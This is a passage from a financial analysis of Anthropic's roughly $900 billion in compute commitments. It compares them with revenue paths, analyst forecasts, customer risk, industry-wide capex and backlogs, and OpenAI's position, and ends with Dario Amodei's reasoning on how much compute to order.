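
In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic put the payments due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, at $69.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). The November 10 amendment raised this to $70.7 billion. By the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports, Anthropic expects to have incurred $451.6 billion, half of the $900.9 billion total. Subtraction gives the rest of the schedule:

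| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The yearly bill therefore rises by about two thirds after September 2027, though probably not all at once. If it rose at a constant rate, that rate would be about 25% a year, and Anthropic would owe roughly $138 billion in the twelve months to September 2030.

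Payments after 2030 average $30 billion a year, but they will be far higher in the early 2030s than in the early 2040s because the Google, Microsoft and Amazon contracts all end by 2036.

A late data centre would delay some payments. Sean points out that Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum amounts only as they deliver the capacity.

### Three revenue paths

The paths below are arithmetic on Anthropic's published figures, not forecasts. Each starts from third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and covers the 17 quarters from October 2026 to December 2030. Revenue grows by the same percentage every quarter, so the total is

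$16.956 billion × (g + g² + … + g¹⁷),

where g is 1 for flat revenue, 1.107 for growth of 50% a year and 1.189 for revenue that doubles every year.

| Path | Revenue, first 12 months | Revenue to the end of 2030 | Share taken by the $451.6 billion | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $68 billion | $288 billion | 157% | $68 billion |
| Up 50% a year | $88 billion | $810 billion | 56% | $328 billion |
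| Doubling every year | $107 billion | $1,921 billion | 24% | $1,014 billion |

With flat revenue, Anthropic would fall $163 billion short of the payments due by 2030, even if it had no other costs. With 50% annual growth, it could make the payments and have $358 billion left for everything else. If revenue doubled every year, the commitments would be small by comparison, but Anthropic would have to reach $1 trillion in annual sales by 2030.

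Total revenue depends on when the growth starts. If revenue in the first twelve months already averaged 50% more than the third-quarter pace, and each later year was 50% above the one before, the total would be $955 billion rather than $810 billion. The commitments would equal 47% of that.

The paths leave out salaries, taxes, interest and any future contracts. They also leave out the $150 billion to $175 billion of compute that has no fixed price yet, some of which Anthropic will use before 2031. If $100 billion of that fell due before 2031, revenue would have to grow about 30% a year instead of 21% to cover the payments alone, and nearly 60% instead of 48% to hold them at 58% of revenue. However, the paths could overstate the payments because they assume that Anthropic pays for everything it has signed, including contracts it could leave.

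The first year is harder than the four-year totals suggest. Even if revenue doubled over the next twelve months, the $70.7 billion due would take 66% of it, up from the 58% that compute took in the third quarter. If revenue grew by 50%, the payments would take 80%. To hold the share at 58%, revenue would have to grow by about 25% every quarter, or well over double in a year. Sacra's estimate that annualized revenue rose 23% between July and the end of October suggests that Anthropic was just short of this pace, though one estimate over three months is weak evidence. Meeting the payments gets easier after the first year, because steady revenue growth of 50% would exceed the 25% rise in payments.

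At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans its computing commitments around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, an outcome it expects to beat about nine times in ten, according to EconoTimes. By that standard, revenue growth below 21% a year should have less than a one-in-ten chance, unless Anthropic is counting on its cash or on leaving some contracts. Amodei said this before Anthropic signed most of the contracts, so the present total may no longer meet that standard.

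### What forecasters expect

The published forecasts range from growth that would barely cover the payments to growth that would cover them three times over.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, set out three cases for 2030 in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), published on June 9. Anthropic's internal forecasts reportedly pointed to $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*. The same article gives Goldman Sachs's forecast of $685 billion for 2030, the highest of the group.

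| Forecast | Revenue | Growth per year from the third-quarter pace | Share the commitments would take to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, pessimistic case | $150–200 billion in 2030 | 23–32% | 79–95% |
| PitchBook, middle case | $250–350 billion in 2030 | 40–52% | 54–68% |
| PitchBook, optimistic case | $400–500 billion in 2030 | 58–67% | 41–48% |
| Anthropic, internal | $190–200 billion in 2028 | 72–77% | 34–37%, if the pace lasted to 2030 |
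| Goldman Sachs | $685 billion in 2030 | 81% | About 32% |

(The last two columns are calculated by the same method as the three paths, so they assume steady growth.)

Only the pessimistic case would put Anthropic in serious trouble. Even then, PitchBook expected Anthropic to have $25 billion to $40 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) in 2030. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the payment schedule. Payments averaging $117 billion a year would leave only $33 billion to $83 billion of 2030 revenue for all other costs. Rolfes wrote in June, months before anyone outside the company could see the schedule.

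Rolfes also proposed a way to test whether the drop in Anthropic's compute costs relative to revenue would last. Anthropic projected that compute would cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, well below the first-quarter figure, but SpaceX was charging a reduced price at the time. PitchBook therefore looked to the third quarter, when SpaceX would charge its full price. Compute actually cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third, so by this test some of the second quarter's improvement was temporary. The third-quarter figure still leaves a margin of 42% after all compute costs, within the 40% to 50% range that Rolfes assumed for the middle case.

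Meeting the payments is easier than justifying the share price. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's margin at 44% and said it had to reach 70% to support the valuation then under discussion.

### Why faster growth may not bring in cash

Goldman's forecast deserves a closer look because it also covers costs. The bank gave it to a prospective investor while Anthropic was marketing its shares. 凤凰网科技's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026), a Chinese digest of reports by the Financial Times and Bloomberg, gives these figures:

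| | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $52 billion | $136 billion | $442 billion | About $685 billion |
| Operating result | No figure | –$40.4 billion | Profit | $65.2 billion |
| Free cash flow | No figure | –$65.7 billion | Negative | $33.6 billion |

Goldman expects Anthropic's sales to grow about two and a half times in 2027 and its operating loss to peak that year. Its forecasts of $136 billion in revenue and a $40.4 billion loss imply costs of about $176 billion. Anthropic's signed commitments for 2027 are about $82 billion, if the payments are spread evenly within each period of the schedule. Staff and other expenses account for some of the difference, but much of it must be compute that Anthropic had not yet agreed to buy.

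Goldman expects Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion on computing in 2030, Stanciuc reports, more than three times the average annual commitment for the years before it. Dividing $685 billion in revenue by $400 billion gives a revenue-to-compute ratio of 1.71, almost the same as the 1.72 of the third quarter of 2026. Goldman's analysts therefore think Anthropic can become ten times larger without becoming much more efficient by this measure.

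PitchBook's middle case projects about half as much revenue in 2030 as Goldman does, but $75 billion to $120 billion of free cash flow, two to four times Goldman's figure. The two firms disagree more about how much additional computing Anthropic will choose to buy than about whether it can pay what it already owes. If Goldman is right, fast growth will cover the existing contracts, but Anthropic will take on larger commitments and need outside money or savings until 2030.

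Goldman's revenue forecast may be too high. Goldman is one of the banks leading the share sale, so it gains if investors are optimistic. Its forecast is also well above Anthropic's internal one. If revenue grew at a steady rate between Goldman's 2027 and 2029 figures, it would reach about $245 billion in 2028, some $45 billion more than the top of Anthropic's range. But Goldman's starting figure, $52 billion for 2026, looks cautious. It implies $18.8 billion in the fourth quarter, and Sacra estimates that Anthropic was already selling at a rate of $20 billion a quarter at the end of October.

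Other analysts are far less optimistic. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, which makes sense only if revenue, margins or both turn out much lower than Goldman expects.

### Customers can leave before the contracts end

All these growth rates depend on customers who are mostly free to cut back or leave, while Anthropic's supply contracts run for years. Kahn calls this a mismatch that could squeeze the company badly if business conditions change. Anthropic wrote in its public S-1 that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline over time.

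A modest drop in demand could leave Anthropic with too little revenue to pay its suppliers. On the path with 50% growth, it takes in $88 billion in the first twelve months and owes suppliers $70.7 billion. If customers spent 20% less, revenue would be about $70.4 billion, slightly less than the supplier payments alone.

In June, customers had contracts for $10.8 billion of future services. That equals 15% of the payments due in the first twelve months, or less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The timing of even this revenue may be uncertain, because customers' usage affects when Anthropic can record it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

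Losing just two customers could have cut Anthropic's 2025 revenue by almost a quarter. Two unnamed companies each supplied 12% of it, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters's account of the September draft. Together they paid about $1.1 billion. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools that help programmers write code, but nobody has confirmed it. If the guess is right, the risk is greater, because both tools also offer models from OpenAI and Google. Programmers can switch from Claude to a rival in a menu, so Anthropic could lose revenue even if neither Cursor nor GitHub ended a contract.

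By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's top five customers together supplied 21% of its revenue, a smaller share than the top two had in 2025. Losing all five would still reduce its revenue by around $14 billion a year, equal to a fifth of what it owes suppliers in the first twelve months.

Customers who are free to leave may still stay. PitchBook estimated in June that existing customers were spending about 40% more than a year earlier. More than 1,000 companies were paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months before. Rolfes argued that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, lasts only six to twelve months, but the cost of switching lasts longer because companies build Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. These are good reasons to doubt that many customers will leave suddenly. But Rolfes warned that the 40% estimate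 would be too high if Google and Amazon supplied more than a quarter of revenue, since spending by partners is a weaker sign of ordinary demand.

Anthropic could also keep its customers and still not get the growth it needs. In the Morningstar interview, Rolfes described a constant back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI and said that Anthropic needs customers to settle on one. A company that keeps Claude for its old work and gives its new work to a rival would count as a retained customer but add none of that growth.

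### The price of AI work

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Kahn notes that Anthropic warned investors it might have to lower its token prices.

When prices fall, Anthropic must sell more tokens to earn the same revenue. If the price of a token falls by 30% in a year, customers have to buy 2.1 times as many tokens for revenue to grow by 50%. If the price halves, they have to buy three times as many.

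Whether falling prices make the payments harder to meet depends on why prices fall. Suppose Anthropic finds a way to answer the same question with half the computing and passes the saving on to customers. The chips it has already promised to pay for can then answer twice as many questions, and if customers buy twice as much, revenue stays the same. But if a rival, perhaps one of the cheaper Chinese developers, sells an equally good model for half the price and Anthropic has to match it without becoming more efficient, the same chips bring in half as much money, while the payments to Google, Amazon and Broadcom do not change.

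Cheaper chips could cause a similar problem unless the suppliers' prices adjust over time. If better hardware made computing much cheaper in 2029, a competitor with shorter contracts could buy at the new price while Anthropic might still be paying the old one.

### What Anthropic could fall back on

Anthropic can pay its suppliers from its cash reserves as well as its revenue. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, and its share sale added to that. Anthropic planned to sell 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *S-1/A-3* (2026), dated November 17, the day before it set the final price. That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before bank fees. Existing shareholders were to sell another 23.6 million shares and keep the proceeds. The banks also had an option to buy up to 123.75 million more shares from the company.

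Google, Nvidia and others were to invest a further $26 billion through a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors outside the public offering. Up to $10 billion of this may replace funding Google had already promised, rather than add to it.

Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $5.7 billion, excluding compute and donation matching.

| October 2026 to December 2030, flat revenue | Amount |
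|---|---|
| Revenue | $288 billion |
| Payments under the commitments | –$452 billion |
| Other operating costs at the third-quarter level | –$96 billion |
| Shortfall | –$260 billion |
| Cash on September 30, plus the share sale on the November 17 terms | $214–220 billion |
| Still missing | About $40–45 billion |

Anthropic could come close to paying for everything through 2030 with no revenue growth. The actual shortfall would be somewhat smaller because some of its other costs are shares given to employees rather than cash. Anthropic could also cut staff and other spending if it stopped growing.

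Anthropic could close the gap by getting out of a fifth of the $213.8 billion in commitments that Radar Digital reports as conditional or terminable. Ending its commitment to SpaceX, which is up to $120.5 billion, would probably be enough on its own.

Leaving would also be expensive. PitchBook estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, for duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service. The monthly price at full delivery has since grown about two and a half times, so the estimate is probably too low now. In a slump, however, Anthropic would have idle chips elsewhere and might need less duplicate capacity.

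Reselling unused capacity would protect Anthropic less, even if the contracts allow it. If Anthropic resold $20 billion of idle computing at half the price it pays, it would recover $10 billion.

Revenue could also fall rather than stay flat. If it fell by 20% and stayed there until the end of 2030, Anthropic would lose a further $58 billion and have to leave nearly half of the contracts it may be able to escape. Money spent on idle chips before 2031 would also be unavailable for the payments due afterwards.

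## How large is the gap across the AI industry?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle plan to spend more than $800 billion on capital spending in their current budget years. Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $108 billion a year. The difference of about $700 billion is a poor measure of the industry's gap, because much of the equipment serves other customers and most of it will work for several years. Over its working life, the equipment bought in 2026 needs to bring in very roughly $190 billion to $350 billion a year, and each later year of spending adds to that amount.

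Other companies do nearly all the capital spending behind Anthropic's commitments. The headline of Global Data Center Hub's analysis puts Anthropic's own capital spending at $482 million, less than 1% of what Google spent in the third quarter.

### One dollar in several accounts

Suppose Anthropic promises Google $1 for cloud service in 2028, and Google needs 50 cents' worth of chips and buildings to provide it.

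1. Anthropic signs the contract, and the $1 becomes part of its spending commitments.
2. Google adds the same $1 to its backlog, which is the total of signed sales it has not yet delivered.
3. Google buys the equipment, and the 50 cents becomes capex.
4. In 2028 Anthropic uses the service and pays. The $1 leaves Anthropic's commitments and Google's backlog, and becomes a compute cost for one and revenue for the other. Google charges the 50 cents against its profit over several years.

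Adding the commitment, the backlog and the capex gives $2.50. But Anthropic pays only $1, and Google's 50 cents of capex has to come out of that dollar.

Google also has contracts with its own suppliers. Its parent company, Alphabet, had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments on September 30, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. That is more than Anthropic's total of $900.9 billion, but Alphabet can afford it far more easily. Alphabet's commitments equal less than two years of its revenue at the third-quarter pace, while Anthropic's equal about 13 years of its revenue.

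Double counting can also make the gap look too small. If a business pays $1 for Claude and Anthropic spends 58 cents of it on Amazon's computers, Anthropic reports $1 of revenue and Amazon reports 58 cents, for a total of $1.58 in AI revenue, but only $1 came from a customer outside the industry. The same problem arises with OpenAI. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded that much revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Much of that money had first come from OpenAI's customers or investors.

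The cloud companies' capex also omits some equipment and buildings. The TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom belong to the special purpose vehicles that Epoch AI and others describe, so their cost (nearly $100 billion borrowed in two deals) is not part of Google's capex. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings.

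### What the largest buyers spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the spending plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October. They total $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, up from at least $640 billion in January. *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) puts Oracle's planned spending at $90 billion to $95 billion, but for a financial year that ends in May 2027.

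| Company | Planned capex | Latest quarter | Share of company revenue that quarter | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $78.7 billion | 39% | –$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | 40% | –$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $45.2 billion | 49% | $18.6 billion in the quarter |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | No figure | Negative in the quarter |
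| Oracle | $90–95 billion | $28.5 billion | 147% | –$5.4 billion in the quarter |

(Oracle's quarter is June to August; the others' is July to September.)

The four largest companies had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. They can still pay for their capital spending, since Amazon's operations alone brought in $168.3 billion over the same period, according to Amazon (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined capital spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

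Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for only 65% of third-quarter capital spending. Microsoft spends about two thirds of its capital budget on short-lived equipment, mostly processors, some of which run ordinary business software.

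Meta is the most exposed of the five because it has no established cloud business to help pay for its chips. In June the technology analyst Evans (2026) put its planned capex at well over half of its expected revenue for the year. Meta's AI model, Muse, is expensive to run, but the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

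Cloud companies defend their capital spending by pointing to signed orders. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion at the end of August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts Microsoft's at $677 billion a month later. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with investors, puts AWS's at $578 billion. With Alphabet's $567.7 billion, the four backlogs total nearly $2.5 trillion.

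| Company | Backlog | Anthropic's share | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 7% | At least 32% in June |
| Oracle | $664 billion | No figure | About 45%, if a 2025 contract is unchanged |
| Amazon | $578 billion | 19% | No figure |
| Google | $567.7 billion | 21% | No figure |

Anthropic's share of each supplier's backlog is the minimum for that supplier in Anthropic's November 2 amendment, divided by the backlog. The shares are approximate because Anthropic and Google were still changing their contract in October, after the date of Google's backlog figure.

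OpenAI accounts for at least about 32% of Microsoft's backlog, based on growth figures that Microsoft (2026) gave investors in July. The backlog had grown 84% in a year, to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. It was therefore about $368 billion a year earlier. If none of that was OpenAI's, the other customers' orders grew to about $461 billion, which leaves $217 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. Any amount that OpenAI already owed a year earlier would make its share higher. In January, Microsoft had put the share at about 45% of a $625 billion backlog.

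Oracle's figure rests on a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over about five years. Amazon lists OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter, but gives no amount. (Meta and Oracle are on the same list, so some of the largest buyers of chips also rent computing from one another.)

Microsoft depends on the AI developers much more for future sales than for current ones. Other customers provided nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue in the year to June. If OpenAI failed to pay, Microsoft would lose perhaps a tenth of its current cloud revenue but at least a third of its contracted future sales. It is already buying equipment to serve some of those contracts.

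It is also hard to tell from a backlog when the money will arrive. Microsoft expects to turn about 30% of its backlog, or roughly $200 billion, into revenue within twelve months. Oracle expects to convert about half of its own within three years, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's September call. A larger backlog doesn't always mean more capital spending for the cloud company. Oracle also said that its newest AI contracts, worth more than $30 billion, need no additional capital from it, because some customers pay in advance or bring their own chips.

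### The formula behind the headlines

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known estimate of the industry's gap in *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024. He started with Nvidia's expected chip sales and doubled them twice:

required revenue = chip sales × 2 ÷ (1 – 0.5)

He first doubles the figure because he assumes that chips make up half the full cost of a data centre, with buildings, electricity and backup power making up the rest. He then divides by 0.5, which doubles it again, so that the companies that rent the chips can earn a 50% margin on what they sell.

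Cahn expected Nvidia's chip sales to reach a pace of $150 billion a year by late 2024. That implied $300 billion of data-centre costs, which would require $600 billion of revenue. He subtracted about $100 billion of AI revenue across the industry, using what he considered generous guesses for the large technology companies, and got a gap of $500 billion. The same method had given a gap of $125 billion nine months earlier.

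In its *Technology Report 2025*, the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated that AI's computing needs would require about $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030. Bain calculated that cloud companies can sustain capital spending of around a quarter of their revenue, so they would need $2 trillion in annual revenue. It expected revenue to fall $800 billion short even if companies moved their own computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them.

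In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts estimated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely.

Capex already exceeds Bain's assumption for 2030. If AWS's 65% share of Amazon's capex holds for the whole year, the five companies plan to spend about $745 billion, excluding Amazon's warehouses, robots and satellites. That total covers both chips and buildings, so only the second doubling in Cahn's method applies, which gives about $1.5 trillion in required revenue. Bain's ratio gives $3 trillion. After subtracting the $108 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI take in, the gap would be $1.4 trillion by Cahn's method or $2.9 trillion by Bain's.

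Both results overstate the gap in AI revenue because they count every server as an AI server and leave out the AI revenue that Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from their own products. Bain also meant its ratio for a mature industry, in which companies mostly replace or gradually extend what they have. Mobile networks, which Evans uses as a comparison, spend about $200 billion a year against roughly $1 trillion of revenue, or 20%. AWS's third-quarter capex was 111% of its sales. That would be ruinous if it were permanent, but it is easier to defend for a business that expects to grow more than 40% a year.

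### How long chips last

Cahn's formula compares one year's chip purchases with one year's revenue. This works when spending is steady, because the yearly cost of wear and replacement then equals yearly spending. When spending is rising quickly, the formula overstates the current gap, because most of the equipment is new and will bring in revenue for years.

A fairer test spreads the cost over the equipment's life. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last between seven and forty years. The table applies that split to the $745 billion and assumes the data centres last twenty years.

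| Life of the servers | Yearly cost of the 2026 purchases | Revenue needed each year for a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $175 billion | $350 billion |
| 4 years | $135 billion | $270 billion |
| 6 years | $95 billion | $190 billion |

These amounts exclude electricity, staff and interest, so the real requirement is higher. They also cover only one year of purchases. If the five companies kept buying at the 2026 rate, after six years the cost would reach about $560 billion a year and the required revenue about $1.1 trillion. Cahn's method therefore reasonably shows where the industry is heading if spending stays this high, though it exaggerates today's shortfall.

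The best recent evidence that AI chips have a long useful life comes from Oracle. It renewed or resold every AI chip contract that expired between June and August, at a price 20% higher than before, and most of the chips were at least four years old.

But these chips date from 2022 or earlier, before the AI boom, so there are probably few of them compared with the more than 300,000 that Oracle delivered in that one quarter. Customers were also renewing during a shortage, when an old chip is better than none. Evans expects the shortage to be temporary because so much new capacity is on the way and AI models are quickly becoming cheaper to run. Meta has said it would be willing to rent out spare capacity if it had bought too much. Evans argues that if Meta did so because AI in general needed less computing, other owners would be trying to rent out theirs too. A chip that still worked after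 six years might then earn very little in the last three.

### Whose margin?

Cahn's 50% margin is for the company that rents the chips, such as Anthropic, and doesn't include a separate profit for the cloud company that owns them. In the third quarter, AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of sales, a margin of 39%. Google Cloud's margin was 36%, calculated from figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

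At these margins, a cloud provider would charge about $1.60 for every $1 of data-centre cost. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute, so at that rate it would need about $2.75 of revenue for every $1.60 it spent on cloud service. Cahn's formula requires only $2 of revenue for each $1 of data-centre cost. Allowing for both companies' profits would raise the revenue needed for the 2026 purchases from $190 billion to about $260 billion a year, even with a six-year chip life.

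The cloud margins probably make AI look more profitable than it is, though. They include older services that may be more profitable, and companies have recorded little of the cost of a chip that arrived in September. As depreciation on the new equipment grows, margins will fall unless revenue rises with it.

Companies can also survive on a smaller margin than they hope for. With no margin, the 2026 purchases would have to bring in $95 billion to $175 billion a year, plus running costs. A price war could therefore close much of the gap as Cahn defines it, but only because the owners of the chips would have given up their profit.

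Demand is the strongest argument on the other side. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Because of this demand, Evans rejects the comparison with the fibre-optic networks of around 2000, which telephone companies built far ahead of demand. However, part of today's demand comes from AI developers that pay with investors' money, the largest of which is OpenAI.

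### OpenAI on the same measures

OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth more than Anthropic's and has less revenue to pay for them. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
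| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted costs per dollar of revenue | $0.85 | $2.09 |
| Annualized revenue | About $80 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Signed compute contracts | $671.5 billion | About $725 billion |
| Contracts divided by a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace | 10 | 18 |

AIStockWire's unofficial count implies that OpenAI's contracts total about $725 billion. Its headline attributes 89% of $1.57 trillion to OpenAI and Anthropic together, and subtracting Anthropic's $671.5 billion leaves OpenAI's share. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. His figure may cover different things from AIStockWire's, much as Anthropic's $750 billion included deals it had not signed.

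The revenue figures are not quite comparable either. Evans explains that Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when a partner such as Amazon sells Claude, while OpenAI counts only what it receives after a partner takes its share. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's usual method gave $20 billion less. Increasing OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion would bring it to about $14 billion. Anthropic's lead would then shrink from 70% to about 20%, and OpenAI's contracts would equal 13 years of revenue, but its loss would still be $10.9 billion.

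OpenAI's growth has also slowed recently. Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months. The company says it is growing rapidly.

There is no published figure for OpenAI's total compute cost for the quarter. But dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German news report, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion between July and September, compared with an average of about $6 billion a quarter over the previous year. If that is right, OpenAI paid Microsoft as much as it earned from all its customers. Some of the money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and not a charge for computing. But OpenAI also rents computing from Oracle and Amazon, so its ratio of revenue to compute cost was probably close to 1 or below it, while Anthropic's was 1.72.

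## Why does Anthropic commit so far ahead, and does this limit its freedom to slow down?

Anthropic orders computing power years ahead because data centres take a year or two to build and because it expects customers to want more AI than the available chips can supply. Its contracts allow it to slow its research for weeks or months. But if a slowdown held revenue flat for two years, Anthropic might have to spend about two thirds of its cash to keep paying its suppliers.

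### The case for buying early

Anthropic told investors in the September draft of its prospectus that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", KSL reports. If that is right, Anthropic will lose sales if it reserves too few chips.

Anthropic also has to outbid richer companies. Forlini quotes the public S-1 as calling the market for compute "intensely competitive" and describing Anthropic's rivals there as "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies". Google and Amazon can buy chips with money from advertising and retail. Anthropic can partly make up for having less cash by promising payments for many years, which its suppliers can borrow against.

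A company that runs short of chips can rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, but at a higher price. Otherwise it has to cap how much its customers use, answer them more slowly or take machines away from its researchers. Caps and slow answers are risky when customers can easily switch to a rival.

Anthropic made this case in a document meant to sell shares. Evans, the technology analyst, expects the shortage to be temporary. If he is right, some of Anthropic's contracts will outlast the shortage that justified them.

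### A bet on growth

Suppose the forecasting firm, which takes in $200,000 a year, must order computers today for use in two years. By then, its customers might want $600,000 of forecasts a year (three times as much as now) or $2 million (ten times as much). Each dollar of computing can serve $2 of sales. The firm can't add or return machines later, and it has no other costs.

| Computing ordered | If demand grows threefold | If demand grows tenfold |
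|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 profit | $300,000 profit, $1.4 million of sales turned away |
| $600,000 | No profit | $600,000 profit, $800,000 of sales turned away |
| $1 million | $400,000 loss | $1 million profit |

If both outcomes are equally likely, each order brings an average profit of $300,000. But the firm could lose twice its current annual revenue on the largest order. A firm with savings might take that risk, while one without savings could go bankrupt before the growth arrived.

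Profit margins also affect how much to order. On average, another dollar of computing pays for itself if

chance that customers will need it × sales it can serve > $1.

If a dollar of computing brings in $2 of sales, extra capacity is worth ordering only when the chance that customers will need it is above 50%. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of 1.72, the chance must be above 58%. However, that ratio includes the compute used for research. Serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so a dollar of compute spent on serving them brought in almost $7. By this measure, extra capacity is worth ordering even if the chance is only 15%.

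This helps explain why a company with high margins would rather order too much than too little. But the rule assumes that prices hold up when there are too many chips, and that the company can survive being wrong.

### What Dario Amodei said about bankruptcy

Anthropic's chief executive described the same problem in a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic already had to decide how much compute to reserve for that time.

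Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He gave two examples of forecasting errors that would leave revenue even lower: $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

Amodei therefore planned for "hundreds of billions, not trillions", and accepted that Anthropic would run short of capacity if revenue kept growing tenfold. The headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying "then you go bankrupt", but he was describing an order he had decided not to place. He said things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to get into financial trouble with its actual orders, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

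Amodei was less sure about customers than about the technology. He guessed that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" were one or two years away, and that the trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five at most. If an AI system found a cure for a disease, for instance, a company would still have to manufacture the drug and get it approved.

He also gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company's profits. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to train new models. The other half serves customers and brings in $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. It has to choose its total compute in advance, but demand determines how much is left for research. The first and last rows below apply his rule to other levels of demand.

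| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | $10 billion loss |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion profit |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion profit |

In this model, a company that buys too much compute ends up with more of it for research. Disappointing sales also give the company a strong reason to use that compute to build a better AI model quickly. Buying too much could therefore speed up AI development as well as strain the company's finances.

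### Do the later contracts fit that caution?

Anthropic signed most of its contracts after the interview. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and leases that hadn't started totaled at most $104.8 billion, about ten times the annualized revenue Amodei mentioned, or less if some of the commitments overlapped. By November 10, 2026, commitments had reached $900.9 billion, about 11 times Sacra's estimate of annualized revenue at the end of October. Anthropic's commitments thus seem to have grown roughly in step with its revenue.

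Anthropic's revenue rose from about $10 billion to $80 billion in ten months, slightly faster than the tenfold yearly growth that Amodei had considered too risky to rely on. Much of the increase in computing commitments is therefore a response to growth that had already happened.

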